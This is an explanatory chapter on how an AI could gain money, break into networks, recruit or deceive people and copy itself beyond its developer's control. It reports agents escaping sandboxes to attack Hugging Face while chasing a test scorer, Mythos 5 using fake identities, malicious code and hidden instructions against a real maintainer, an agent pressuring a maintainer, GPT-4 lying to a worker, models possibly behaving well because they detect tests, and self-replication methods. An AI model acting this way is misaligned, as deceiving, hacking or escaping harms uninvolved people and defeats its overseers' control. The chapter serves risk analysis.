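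Running a business tests some of the skills that the index leaves out. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. Claude lost money, selling metal cubes for less than it had paid for them and letting staff talk it into discounts. When the companies repeated the experiment with newer models later that year, the shop mostly made a profit, although people could still persuade the models to accept bad deals.

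Andon Labs also runs a simulation, *Vending-Bench 2*, in which an agent starts with $500 and manages a vending machine business for a year. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000, after promising refunds that it didn't pay and agreeing with competitors to fix prices. Andon Labs had instructed it to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, so it was following instructions rather than a hidden goal of its own. The result is still relevant to motive, because the model sacrificed honesty towards customers for profit. Both tests used models well behind the best of late 2026.

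These sums are tiny compared with what it would take to threaten a government. A patient AI could let its earnings grow, but many companies already have far more money and can use the same models. Earning money matters to the takeover argument mainly as a way to get the first few thousand or million dollars without alarming anyone. Stealing is faster but gives people a reason to look for the AI.

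### Breaking into simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, measures how well models break into computers by having them attack simulated networks called cyber ranges. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's simulated network of a small, weakly defended company.

In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026), the institute reported that both OpenAI models had compromised the range's network without human help in every run they completed. The institute had hardened the network and not deliberately left a way in, so the models had to do original security research. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from earlier in 2026, had never succeeded.

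Several conditions made the task easier than an attack on a real company. The institute had turned off the models' safeguards and, through a setup mistake, had given the models more initial access than it intended. Most importantly, nobody was defending the network. A real company's security team might notice an intruder halfway through and shut it out, so the ranges measure whether a model can find a way in when it has all the time it needs.

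Break-in attempts are also cheap. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168, so $1 million would pay for about 6,000 attempts. If defenders cut the success rate to 1 in 100, about 60 would succeed, assuming the attempts were independent. The real number would be lower, because a company that catches an intruder can warn others and help fix the flaw, and a developer has a good chance of noticing thousands of attacks by its own model.

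AI has also been used to attack real targets, though mostly under human direction. According to the Associated Press, Anthropic reported in 2025 that hackers, very likely from a Chinese state-sponsored group, had used its AI to attack about 30 companies and government agencies. *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) reports that in September 2026, researchers at Google and Anthropic described new cases of state-backed and criminal hackers using swarms of agents to automate attacks. These attacks show that AI hacking skills work against defended organisations, but they give little evidence of what an AI would do alone, because people chose the targets and the aims.

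### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into a real company without anyone telling them to. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit software flaws, on several models. These included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its products to find the limits of the models' ability. It ran the agents in sandboxes and intended them to work separately.

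Agents reached the public internet on 8 July and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers. OpenAI later established that the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, gained full control of at least one, and downloaded four private collections of code. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), investigators from two AI safety organisations counted roughly 1,200 agents that had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of those agents joined the attack.

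The damage was limited. Hugging Face concluded from a log of more than 17,000 attack events that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and credentials (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). It found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets its users download, and OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data.

The agents were trying to pass a test. In its first account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that they had gone to Hugging Face for the test's solutions. METR's investigators concluded instead that the main motive was to learn how the automatic scorer worked. By August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) agreed that most of the agents already had the answers through cheating. They kept going because they thought the scorer would also check how they had got the answers. The scorer didn't check this, so the operation did nothing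 for their scores.

Impossible tasks seem to have been an important cause. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, and OpenAI had let some of them use far more computing per task than its customers can. Azarm, Wei and Nambiar saw the same over-persistence in their Linux administrators, which were less skilled at hacking and had less computing to use.

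Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. It detected the intruder with help from its own AI tools, removed it, rebuilt the affected machines and announced the attack on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. Forlini (2026) recounts in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that on 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July, eight days after the break-in began, and OpenAI began stopping the test runs that day. On 20 July it linked its agents to the attack, and on 21 July it said so publicly. In the meantime, the agents had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

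OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop the agents. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an earlier run of the same test, and they advised that there was no need to stop it. Agent activity then caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI repaired the damage, and the cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, a day before the agents got out again.

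OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. It believes that capable agents can now work around technical controls and take dangerous actions that no person directed, and that many other companies' models will soon be able to do the same. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) made a similar argument and warned that utilities, hospitals and financial firms would face greater risks if defenders ignored the warning.

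Other experts blamed OpenAI. Vishal Misra, a computing professor at Columbia University, told Ortutay that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" and that the sandboxes' security was extremely lax. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, called the hack an example of negligence, not of a super-capable AI going rogue.

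The missed alerts strongly support the charge of negligence. OpenAI also partly agrees with Misra about training. It thinks the unauthorised communication came from exercises that trained agents to work together, and it found that cheating had increased during a training run because the training rewarded it. The missing safeguards also matter, because OpenAI believes the ones in its products would have recognised the activity as unsafe. As Forlini points out, OpenAI has not published the exact instructions it gave the agents, which makes it harder to judge how much those instructions contributed to their behaviour.

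But lax security at OpenAI can't fully explain what happened, because the agents broke into Hugging Face, which was not part of the test and had its own security team. Many organisations are easier targets. Ortutay notes that schools, hospitals and water treatment systems can take years to patch their software and build defences. Even an AI that could get far only where people had been careless would therefore have many targets.

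The incident is weaker evidence about motive. The agents pursued a goal that OpenAI had given them, in ways OpenAI would not have accepted, and none is known to have wanted power for its own ends. But they did adopt instrumental goals. OpenAI found that some agents stopped working on their own tasks to seek access, information and credentials that might be useful to the group. Some recognised that they were attacking a third party and carried on, including one that described the attack as "arguably unauthorized". An ordinary goal and a great deal of persistence were enough to produce this behaviour, so an AI with stranger goals would presumably have at least as much reason to act this way.

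The agents were also clumsy. They got in each other's way, ignored requests to pause and spent days on a check that did not exist. A swarm trying to gain lasting power would have to avoid attracting its target's attention, and this one lasted only a few days inside Hugging Face.

Hugging Face may not have been the first target. In September 2026, researchers linked OpenAI agents to hundreds of malicious packages uploaded in May to RubyGems, a software library that many programmers use. RubyGems had not confirmed the link by mid-September, according to *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* by the Chinese technology column 字母榜 (2026).

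### Amodei's warning about the internet

The Hugging Face attack made Amodei worry about a much larger one. In an essay of 12 September 2026, quoted by Franzen, he wrote that a more capable version of the swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with "a persistent botnet" in 6 to 12 months (March to September 2027). He put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars and expected it to grow if AI became more powerful without the necessary safeguards.

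A botnet is a network of devices that malicious software has hijacked and an operator controls remotely, without their owners noticing. Botnets are old and don't need AI. 字母榜 reports that in March 2026, American, German and Canadian authorities acted against four botnets that had together infected more than 3 million devices, mostly cameras, video recorders and Wi-Fi routers. The operators had used them for hundreds of thousands of attacks, many of which work by flooding a website with traffic until it stops responding. The internet connects billions of devices, so the four botnets together made up well under 1 percent of them.

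Amodei described a botnet run by AI agents instead of a human operator. It would persist because the agents would find new flaws as people fixed the old ones. He was writing about what a more capable swarm *could* do if nobody improved the safeguards, and he used the warning to argue that companies should slow down. He gave few details of how the takeover would happen.

Several security experts thought the idea implausible. Greg Notch, the chief technology officer of the security company Expel, told Sabin that it was "far-fetched" and complained that anyone can invent such plots if they don't have to show how one step leads to the next. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify called a takeover of the entire internet nearly impossible and very expensive, because the internet runs on so many different networks and technologies. A single flaw gives an attacker access only to the machines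 that have it. Defences also improve, and defenders can use the same models as attackers to find flaws and fix them.

Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, objected that an ordinary botnet runs on hijacked devices for almost nothing, while a swarm of AI agents needs models and computing power. A company can watch a swarm that uses its model and cut it off, and if the swarm uses an open model instead, someone has to pay for the computing. Lee called this "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, also told Ortutay that an internet takeover was unlikely any time soon, partly because few computers can run the best models.

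The check Lee describes works only if someone uses it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's own computers, under its own monitoring, and OpenAI took eight days to stop them. Running costs are also less of an obstacle when the developer pays them or the agents can earn or steal the money. Lee's argument is stronger for a swarm that has already lost access to its developer's computers, because it would then have to find suitable hardware and keep paying for it.

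Other security professionals took the danger more seriously, though they were thinking of targets smaller than the entire internet. Rahul Madduluri, a co-founder of the security company Doppel, told Sabin that persistent swarms could already do many billions of dollars in damage, since they would only need to compromise a few widely used software providers. This is plausible, because in the 2024 outage one supplier's mistake spread to thousands of organisations that all used the same product. The variety of the internet's technology, which Dhamani pointed to, therefore does not rule out damage on this scale. Jack Nelson, the security chief at the software company Ivanti, added that thousands of agents making "good enough" decisions at machine speed could cause serious disruption.

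Much of the disagreement comes from the phrase "take over", and Dhamani suggested asking what it would mean in practice. Crashing a large part of the internet for a week would be a disaster, but it would shut down services the swarm needed. Secretly controlling millions of cameras and routers would be more useful, and criminals have already shown that this is possible, but such devices are far too weak to run an advanced model. To gain lasting power, the swarm would need to control machines that matter to people, such as those of banks, cloud companies and governments, and keep control while the owners tried to remove it. No AI has done this to a large organisation.

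## How an AI could get people to act for it

An AI that can't break into a system may be able to get someone with access to let it in. People can also do things for an AI that it can't do itself, such as showing identity documents, signing a lease or plugging in a server. It could try to get their help by honest persuasion, deception, payment or threats.

### The AI-box experiments

In the best-known test of whether an AI could persuade a guard to release it, a person plays the AI. *The AI-Box Experiment* (2002), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, sets out the rules. One player is an AI sealed inside a computer, and the other is a gatekeeper who can release it. They exchange text messages for at least two hours. The AI player can use any argument but can't offer the gatekeeper real money or other rewards outside the game. The gatekeeper can resist in any way, even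 by ignoring the arguments or dropping out of character, but must keep talking until the time is up. Afterwards the players announce who won and keep the conversation secret.

Yudkowsky played the AI five times. He won the first two games, which were for small stakes, against people who had said they would not let the AI out. In *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!* (2008), he wrote that other people then offered him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. He won one of those three games, lost the other two and stopped playing.

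Three wins in five games is consistent with a true success rate from about 15 to 95 percent. Because the transcripts are secret, outsiders can't tell whether the gatekeepers gave in to a good argument, got tired, or got carried away by the role-play. Releasing an imaginary AI also hurts nobody, while a real guard might lose a job or go to prison. If we trust that the gatekeepers were really trying to win, the games count against the claim that no warned person would ever give in to text alone. But they are weak evidence of how often a real guard would give in to a real AI.

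The game also depends on a single person's decision. If five people had to agree to release the AI, and it had an independent 60 percent chance of persuading each one, its chance of persuading all five would be about 8 percent. The chance would be higher if one argument worked on all of them, or if the first to agree helped persuade the rest.

### What persuasion experiments have measured

In honest persuasion, the AI gives someone true information and real reasons, and the person knows what they are agreeing to. The AI needs to know what the person believes and cares about. It can ask for a vote, an investment or support for a law, and the person may refuse because they disagree. Someone who refuses would have little to report, since making an argument is not misconduct. An AI with misaligned goals could get a lot of help this way, but it could hardly be honest about wanting people to lose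 power permanently.

In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 Americans debated either another person or GPT-4 online for ten minutes. In half of the debates, the opponent received a short profile of the participant, including details such as age, education and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the debated statement from 1 to 5 before and after. GPT-4 with a profile had 81 percent higher odds of moving people towards its side than a human opponent without one. If the human had an even chance, GPT-4 would have about a 64 percent chance. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 26 to 161 percent. Without the profile, GPT-4 did about as well as people.

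In a much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in the UK discuss 707 political issues with 19 models. The most persuasive set-up moved opinions by an average of about 16 points on a 100-point scale compared with a control group, and by about 26 points among people who had initially disagreed. Using personal details to tailor the conversation added less than one point. Filling the conversation with factual claims worked best, but the methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate, and nearly 30 percent of the claims in the most persuasive set-up were inaccurate.

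Both studies measured opinions. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues also measured what people did, in experiments with more than 14,000 participants. Talking to an AI raised the share who signed a real petition by about 20 percentage points. But the AI's effects on people's opinions did not predict its effects on their actions, so a study of opinions may overstate or understate an AI's effect on behaviour.

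Reviews have been cautious. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, concluded that AI-written content can be as persuasive as human-written content in experiments. Uuk and colleagues graded the evidence on persuasion "weakly plausible", the same grade they gave loss of control overall.

### From an opinion to a costly action

A 16-point change in average opinion is almost no evidence of how many employees would copy a model's weights onto a private drive if an AI asked them to. Signing a petition takes a few seconds and carries almost no risk, but an employee who copied the weights could lose their career and go to prison. They could also sleep on the request, talk to a friend or report it to a manager.

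The psychologist Stanley Milgram's experiments in the 1960s are more relevant, because he asked people to do something they believed was harmful. In one version, about two thirds of participants followed an experimenter's instructions to give what they thought were dangerous electric shocks. When the experimenter gave the instructions by telephone, only about a fifth did so, and some participants secretly gave weaker shocks than instructed. An AI would usually give instructions remotely too, and would lack the authority of a scientist at a famous university. Even so, a fifth is a large share if an AI needs only one person and can approach many.

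Persuasion experiments may also underestimate what an AI could do, because most give it only one short conversation with a stranger. An AI that works with someone every day for a year could learn what they worry about and earn their trust by being useful. It could ask for small favours first, then wait until the person was angry with their employer before asking for more. No experiment has measured how much this would help, and an ethical one could not ask people to commit a serious crime.

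### Deception

Deception avoids much of this problem because the person doesn't know what they are helping with. The AI needs to know who normally asks whom for what, and it needs an identity the person will accept. It then asks them to do something routine, such as open a file, reset a password or pay an invoice. The person may refuse if a detail looks wrong or if they check the request through another channel. Someone who spots the trick has good reason to warn colleagues, so a failed attempt can make the next one harder.

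In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) tested how well AI can get people to click on a link in an email. The models looked up each target online and wrote a personal email containing the link. The study divided 101 participants into groups that received different kinds of email. Of those who received the AI's emails, 54 percent clicked, the same share as for emails written by human experts. For generic phishing emails, the share was 12 percent. Clicking on a link is a much smaller step than handing over a password, but it can be enough to let an intruder in.

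People can make expensive mistakes when a request seems like a normal part of their job. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call with what seemed to be senior colleagues but were AI-generated fakes. Human criminals ran the fraud, but an AI can now do the parts that required them to look and sound like someone else.

### Hiring people

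An AI can pay people to act for it even if they have no interest in its aims. It needs to know who has the right skills, what they charge and how to pay them. It can buy any service that people sell, and it can divide a plan into tasks that each look harmless. One person might rent a storage unit, another collect a parcel and a third plug in a computer. Workers may still refuse if the job looks illegal or they doubt they will be paid, and they may ask who the client is.

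The *GPT-4 System Card* (OpenAI, 2023) describes an early case. During testing, GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, and asked for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The worker jokingly asked whether the client was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. Researchers helped GPT-4 use the website, although the story is often told as if the model had acted alone. The case is therefore better evidence that a model would lie to a worker than that it could organise the job.

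By 2026 agents could do much more of the hiring. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents book people for jobs in the physical world. The journalist Reece Rogers signed up and found that most of the work on offer was publicity for AI companies, and that people were directing the agents (*I Tried RentAHuman, Where AI Agents Hired Me to Hype Their AI Startups*, 2026). That spring Andon Labs, the company behind the shop in Anthropic's office, put an agent called Luna in charge of a real shop in San Francisco. Luna advertised for staff, interviewed applicants by phone and chose people to hire, with Andon Labs as their legal employer.

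These cases suggest that an AI with money no longer has serious trouble finding willing workers, but they don't show that it could keep those workers if their interests changed. A worker who learns that their employer is a rogue AI can quit, sell the story or go to the police, and the AI can't sue them. Hired help is therefore most useful for short, ordinary jobs. Hiring people to defend a building against the police would be much harder.

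### Threats

To threaten someone, an AI must know what they fear losing and convince them that it can take that away. It can then ask for things they wouldn't do for any amount of money. But a threat reveals that the AI is hostile and gives its target a strong reason to seek help. Someone with a damaging secret may stay quiet at first, but they know the AI could come back with another demand.

The executive in Anthropic's blackmail experiments was fictional, so the experiments couldn't show whether a real one would have given in. At least one agent has tried to pressure a real person. This agent, known as MJ Rathbun, offered a code change to matplotlib, a free software library for drawing charts, and Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. The agent then published a personal attack on him to get him to reverse the decision (Anthropic, 2026). Shambaugh did not accept the change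 and wrote about the attack publicly. The agent had found nothing very damaging, and a target with more to hide might have reacted differently.

### The attack on a software maintainer

In July 2026, an AI used several kinds of deception against real people during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute ran seven models a total of 122 times on a task that required agents to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It left internet access on so that agents could download tools, and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

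In the most serious run, Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods and failed. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes what the model did next. Mythos 5 concluded that the target network got software from GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and chose a project there whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. It expected malicious code to reach its target if the maintainer accepted that code into the project, a method called a supply-chain attack.

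Mythos 5 used Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, to get around GitHub's sign-up checks. It researched the project's maintainers, submitted a change containing malicious code and emailed the developer to urge approval. It also created several fake identities to add pressure. An outside developer examined the code and warned it was malicious. Mythos 5 then edited its earlier activity to look harmless, called the problem an "honest mistake" and appeared to correct it while trying to put the malicious code back. The maintainer never approved the change, and Mythos 5 carried on until it reached the limit on how much text it could process.

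It also sent files and messages to real people to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. It planted hidden instructions where it thought other AI systems might read and follow them. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same task, and later agents found and reused its accounts. In the other runs Anthropic examined, Mythos 5 published a fake payment confirmation page to spread malware and tried to log in to a real developer's account.

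The institute noticed on 28 July, when its security team saw data leaving through Tor. It stopped the runs within about an hour and has found no evidence of real-world harm. But it thinks several cases came close to causing harm, and that preventing it depended more on alert people than on any technical barrier.

The test conditions partly explain this behavior. In some runs, the institute's instructions mistakenly prohibited use of the network needed for the intended solution, which made the task seem impossible without breaking the rules. The institute also hadn't told the agents not to deceive people, because it assumed that well-trained models didn't need that instruction. But Mythos 5 also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. As with the agents that attacked Hugging Face, its apparent motive was to finish the task, and nothing suggests that it sought lasting power.

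### Did Mythos 5 know that the maintainer was real?

During the attack, Mythos 5 called its targets "personas" and wrote that they were part of the exercise. If it sincerely believed this, the attack was a factual mistake and would be weaker evidence of how it treats people. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation by replaying the incident in a simulation with no internet access.

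Agents on long tasks regularly replace their history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. In some replays they asked the model directly about the situation, and after about four additions it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. In others they let it continue the task, and it attacked in every replay, even with all 16 additions. The researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

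A simple mistake can't explain this gap between its answers and its actions. Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in a form of motivated reasoning, in which its goal of completing the task influenced its conclusions. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, although human programmers use such files too. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification. All of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and that conclusion allowed the attack to continue.

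The explanation relies on the model's own account of its reasoning, which may not reflect what caused its behaviour. The replays were also simulations, and Mythos 5 may have detected this. But the same gap appeared in other models. Six of the seven in the replays, all but Claude Opus 5.5, often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people.

### Results for newer models

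Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 new simulated scenarios, each with a hacking task and an opportunity to attack someone unconnected with the task. They recorded how often each of eight models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reasons the models gave for not doing so.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
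| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's attack rate of zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because a model that stops only when an attack is too difficult may attack once it becomes more capable. The rate did rise across OpenAI's models, from zero for GPT-5.5 to 7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 percent for GPT-6 Astra. But GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89 percent of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it may have attacked more freely than it would in a setting it believed was real.

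Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) acknowledged that Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of its 43 runs, and called its conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Anthropic's later models did much better. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic suggested better training may have contributed. However, the institute could not rule out that the newer models behaved well because they knew they were being tested. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was being tested in only 2 percent of its runs, while the newer Claude models did so much more often.

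These scenarios can't show whether the improvement is real. A model that recognises a test may also have learned to care about the rules, but a patient AI with misaligned goals would produce the same result. Anthropic's wider search is somewhat more informative about how often this happens. After incidents in which its models reached the internet during tests, Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts flagged by an initial scan. Claude found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others as severe.

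### Does the cleverer side win?

Many takeover scenarios assume that an AI much more intelligent than people would beat them in almost any contest, as a chess program does. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman disputed this in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"* (2022). Chess has fixed rules and a board that both players can see in full. In politics or business, chance and missing information make the distant future so hard to predict that extra thinking soon stops helping much, and a brilliant twenty-year plan may do little better than a decent one.

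Barak and Edelman also argued that AI has its biggest advantage in tasks with short time horizons and clear feedback, such as writing code or finding software flaws. People can use AI for these tasks without giving it long-term goals of its own. A scheming AI would then face people with very capable AI tools. Its only advantage would be in long-term strategy, where Barak and Edelman expect extra intelligence to help least.

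Data on business leaders are consistent with the first part of the argument. *Are CEOs Born Leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2018) compared Swedish men's scores on military entrance tests with their later careers. The typical chief executive of a large company was in the top 17 percent for cognitive ability, well above average but far from exceptional. But people may differ much less from each other than from a superhuman AI, so the data are weak evidence about such an AI.

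The usual reply is that an AI would have advantages besides cleverness. It could hold thousands of conversations at once, work without sleep and wait years for an opportunity. Copies of it could share what they learned. It could also revise its plan every day, so it wouldn't need to start with a perfect twenty-year plan. Small advantages can add up. A side with a 55 percent chance of winning each of 101 independent contests has about an 84 percent chance of winning most of them, although in real conflicts a single bad loss can end the campaign.

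The persuasion studies partly support Barak and Edelman. Hackenburg and colleagues found that extra training in persuasion, and instructions on how to persuade, mattered more than model size. The models persuaded people mostly by making many claims, and there was no sign of a psychological trick that works on everyone. The models' reliance on many claims also fits the reply, since producing relevant claims quickly is an advantage that comes from speed and knowledge. But none of these models was far beyond human ability in general, so the results can't rule out that a much more capable one would find better methods.

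Games of negotiation are a more direct test. In Diplomacy, seven players make private deals and often break them while fighting over a map of Europe. In 2022, Meta's program Cicero played 40 online games against people and scored more than twice the average. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan et al., 2024) found that Cicero won mainly through strategy, and that people were still better at persuading and deceiving. An AI may therefore beat people in a contest that includes persuasion without being especially persuasive. Diplomacy still has fixed rules and a board that everyone can see, so it doesn't answer Barak and Edelman's point about the messier real world.

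How much an AI gains by asking many people for help depends on what people do when they refuse. Suppose it asks strangers for illegal help, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of agreeing. If the others ignore it, 5,000 requests give it a better than 99 percent chance of finding at least one helper. Now suppose each person also has a 1 in 100 chance of reporting it, and the first report ends the campaign. Its chance of finding a helper before then is only about 9 percent, no matter how many people it could contact. These numbers are invented, and in practice a single report may achieve nothing if nobody connects it to the others. In the attack on the GitHub project, one outsider publicly warned the maintainer, who acted on the warning, but Mythos 5 could still try other people until its run ended.

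## Running copies on computers its developer does not control

The agents that attacked Hugging Face and the software maintainer in July 2026 ran on computers that their developers or testers controlled, so people could stop them. An AI running on such computers can earn money, win people over and break into companies, but its developer can still switch it off.

Switching off the original does not stop copies running elsewhere. Someone has to find every copy and get whoever controls each machine to shut it down.

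### What replication requires

To replicate without human help, an AI needs a copy of its weights, machines that can run them, a way to pay for those machines or use them without paying, and the ability to keep the copies running.

A model that answers questions on a server uses its weights to produce every word, but it usually can't open the file that holds them. The file is also large, and a terabyte takes about 22 hours to transfer at 100 megabits per second, which gives a developer time to notice. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had begun limiting how fast data could leave the systems that hold its models' weights.

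The machines need a lot of fast memory, which in practice means specialised chips that most computers on the internet don't have. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), researchers at the AI safety organisation Palisade Research suggest that the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding servers that have suitable chips, are reachable and are easy to break into.

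Renting avoids the search but costs money every hour, and a cloud company may ask who the customer is. Stolen access is free until the owner notices the missing capacity. After a copy starts, the AI still has to pay any bills, repair broken software and move when a provider closes its account. A new copy of the weights contains no record of what earlier copies did, so the AI also has to pass on its plan and notes.

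### Closed and open weights

The developer of a closed model, such as Claude or GPT, keeps the weights and sells access to the model. To run independently, a closed model would first have to get its weights out of the company. If it instead used the developer's service through a customer account, the developer could close the account.

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as Alibaba's Qwen or Google's Gemma, so the model wouldn't need to steal them to copy itself. Its developer can't switch off copies that other people run, and users can retrain the model to remove its refusals. The remaining obstacles are getting machines and money, and keeping the copies running.

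A closed model that could not copy itself might instead install an open model and give it instructions. The open model would probably be less capable, and might not keep working towards the first model's goals once they lost contact. That would give the first model reason to hesitate if it cared about preserving its goals, as Bostrom expects most AIs would.

### Tests up to 2025

RepliBench, which the UK AI Security Institute published in 2025, tests the parts of replication separately: getting resources, copying out weights, setting up copies on new machines and keeping access to them. It has 86 tasks in 20 families, according to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026). Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50 percent on 15 of the 20 families. A task counts as solved if the model succeeds at least once in ten attempts, which is generous because a model with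 a 10 percent chance per attempt would pass about 65 percent of the time.

UK AISI tested seven models and found that none could yet do every part of running copies of itself on outside computers. They did well at tasks such as using a cloud provider's website, but badly at setting up copies and keeping access. The institute also warned that a model that could do all the parts might still fail to combine them.

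In another 2025 study, Pan and colleagues reported that Qwen2.5-32B, a fairly small open model, replicated itself in 70 percent of attempts. They had given it direct access to the target machine, so it didn't have to find, rent or break into one. This result doesn't contradict the earlier study, because copying files to a machine that is already open is much easier than the whole task.

In their review, Uuk and colleagues found only two usable studies of autonomous replication, one with weak evidence for it and one with weak evidence against it. They graded the evidence "speculative", a lower grade than they gave the evidence on persuasion or self-preservation.

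### Copying by breaking in

In May 2026, Air and colleagues combined hacking and copying in one test. An agent had to break into a server, copy a model and its supporting software onto it, and get the new copy to answer questions. The open models copied their own weights. Claude and GPT had no access to their own weights, so they copied those of Qwen3.5-122B. The reported success rates exclude runs in which a model refused, and including those runs would lower the rates considerably.

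| Model | Runs that produced a working copy | Success rate without refusals | Success rate in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 of 36 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 of 40 | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0 of 50 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 12 of 82 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 9 of 124 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 of 59 | 33% | 27% |

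The rates without refusals better indicate what a model could do if it wanted to replicate. In *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, one expert told Live Science that the new part was the trajectory, with the rate for Anthropic's models rising from 6 to 81 percent within a year.

Copies could also make further copies. In one demonstration, the researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a single instruction on a machine in Canada. It broke into a server in the United States and started a copy there. That copy did the same to a server in Finland, and the copy in Finland reached one in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes. The team measured reliability separately, using Qwen3.5-122B in the laboratory, where the success rate was 19 percent at the first step, 9 percent at the second and 6 percent at the third. If the steps were independent, about one chain in a thousand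 would get through all three at the first try. Copies that can keep trying can be much less reliable and still spread. At a 6 percent success rate, a copy that attacked 20 such servers would produce 1.2 new copies on average.

The servers were far easier targets than most real ones. Each had one simple, deliberate weakness and no defences, and stored login details where the agent could find them. The researchers also told the agent which server to attack and supplied machines with the right chips. Newer models attack hardened networks so well that breaking in is probably no longer the hardest part for the best of them. The supply of suitable machines will limit them for longer.

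### Copying onto household devices

In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (October 2026), Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman asked whether small models could get around that limit by running on cheap devices such as television boxes. They predicted that by the end of 2026, models with 30 billion parameters or fewer (parameters are the numbers that make up the weights) would be able to complete every step of replication in simplified tests.

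The prediction rests on several separate experiments. In one, the researchers themselves split the 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model across 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. It ran at 0.39 tokens per second, according to 量子位's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026). At that speed, 1,000 tokens, each usually a word or part of one, would take about 43 minutes.

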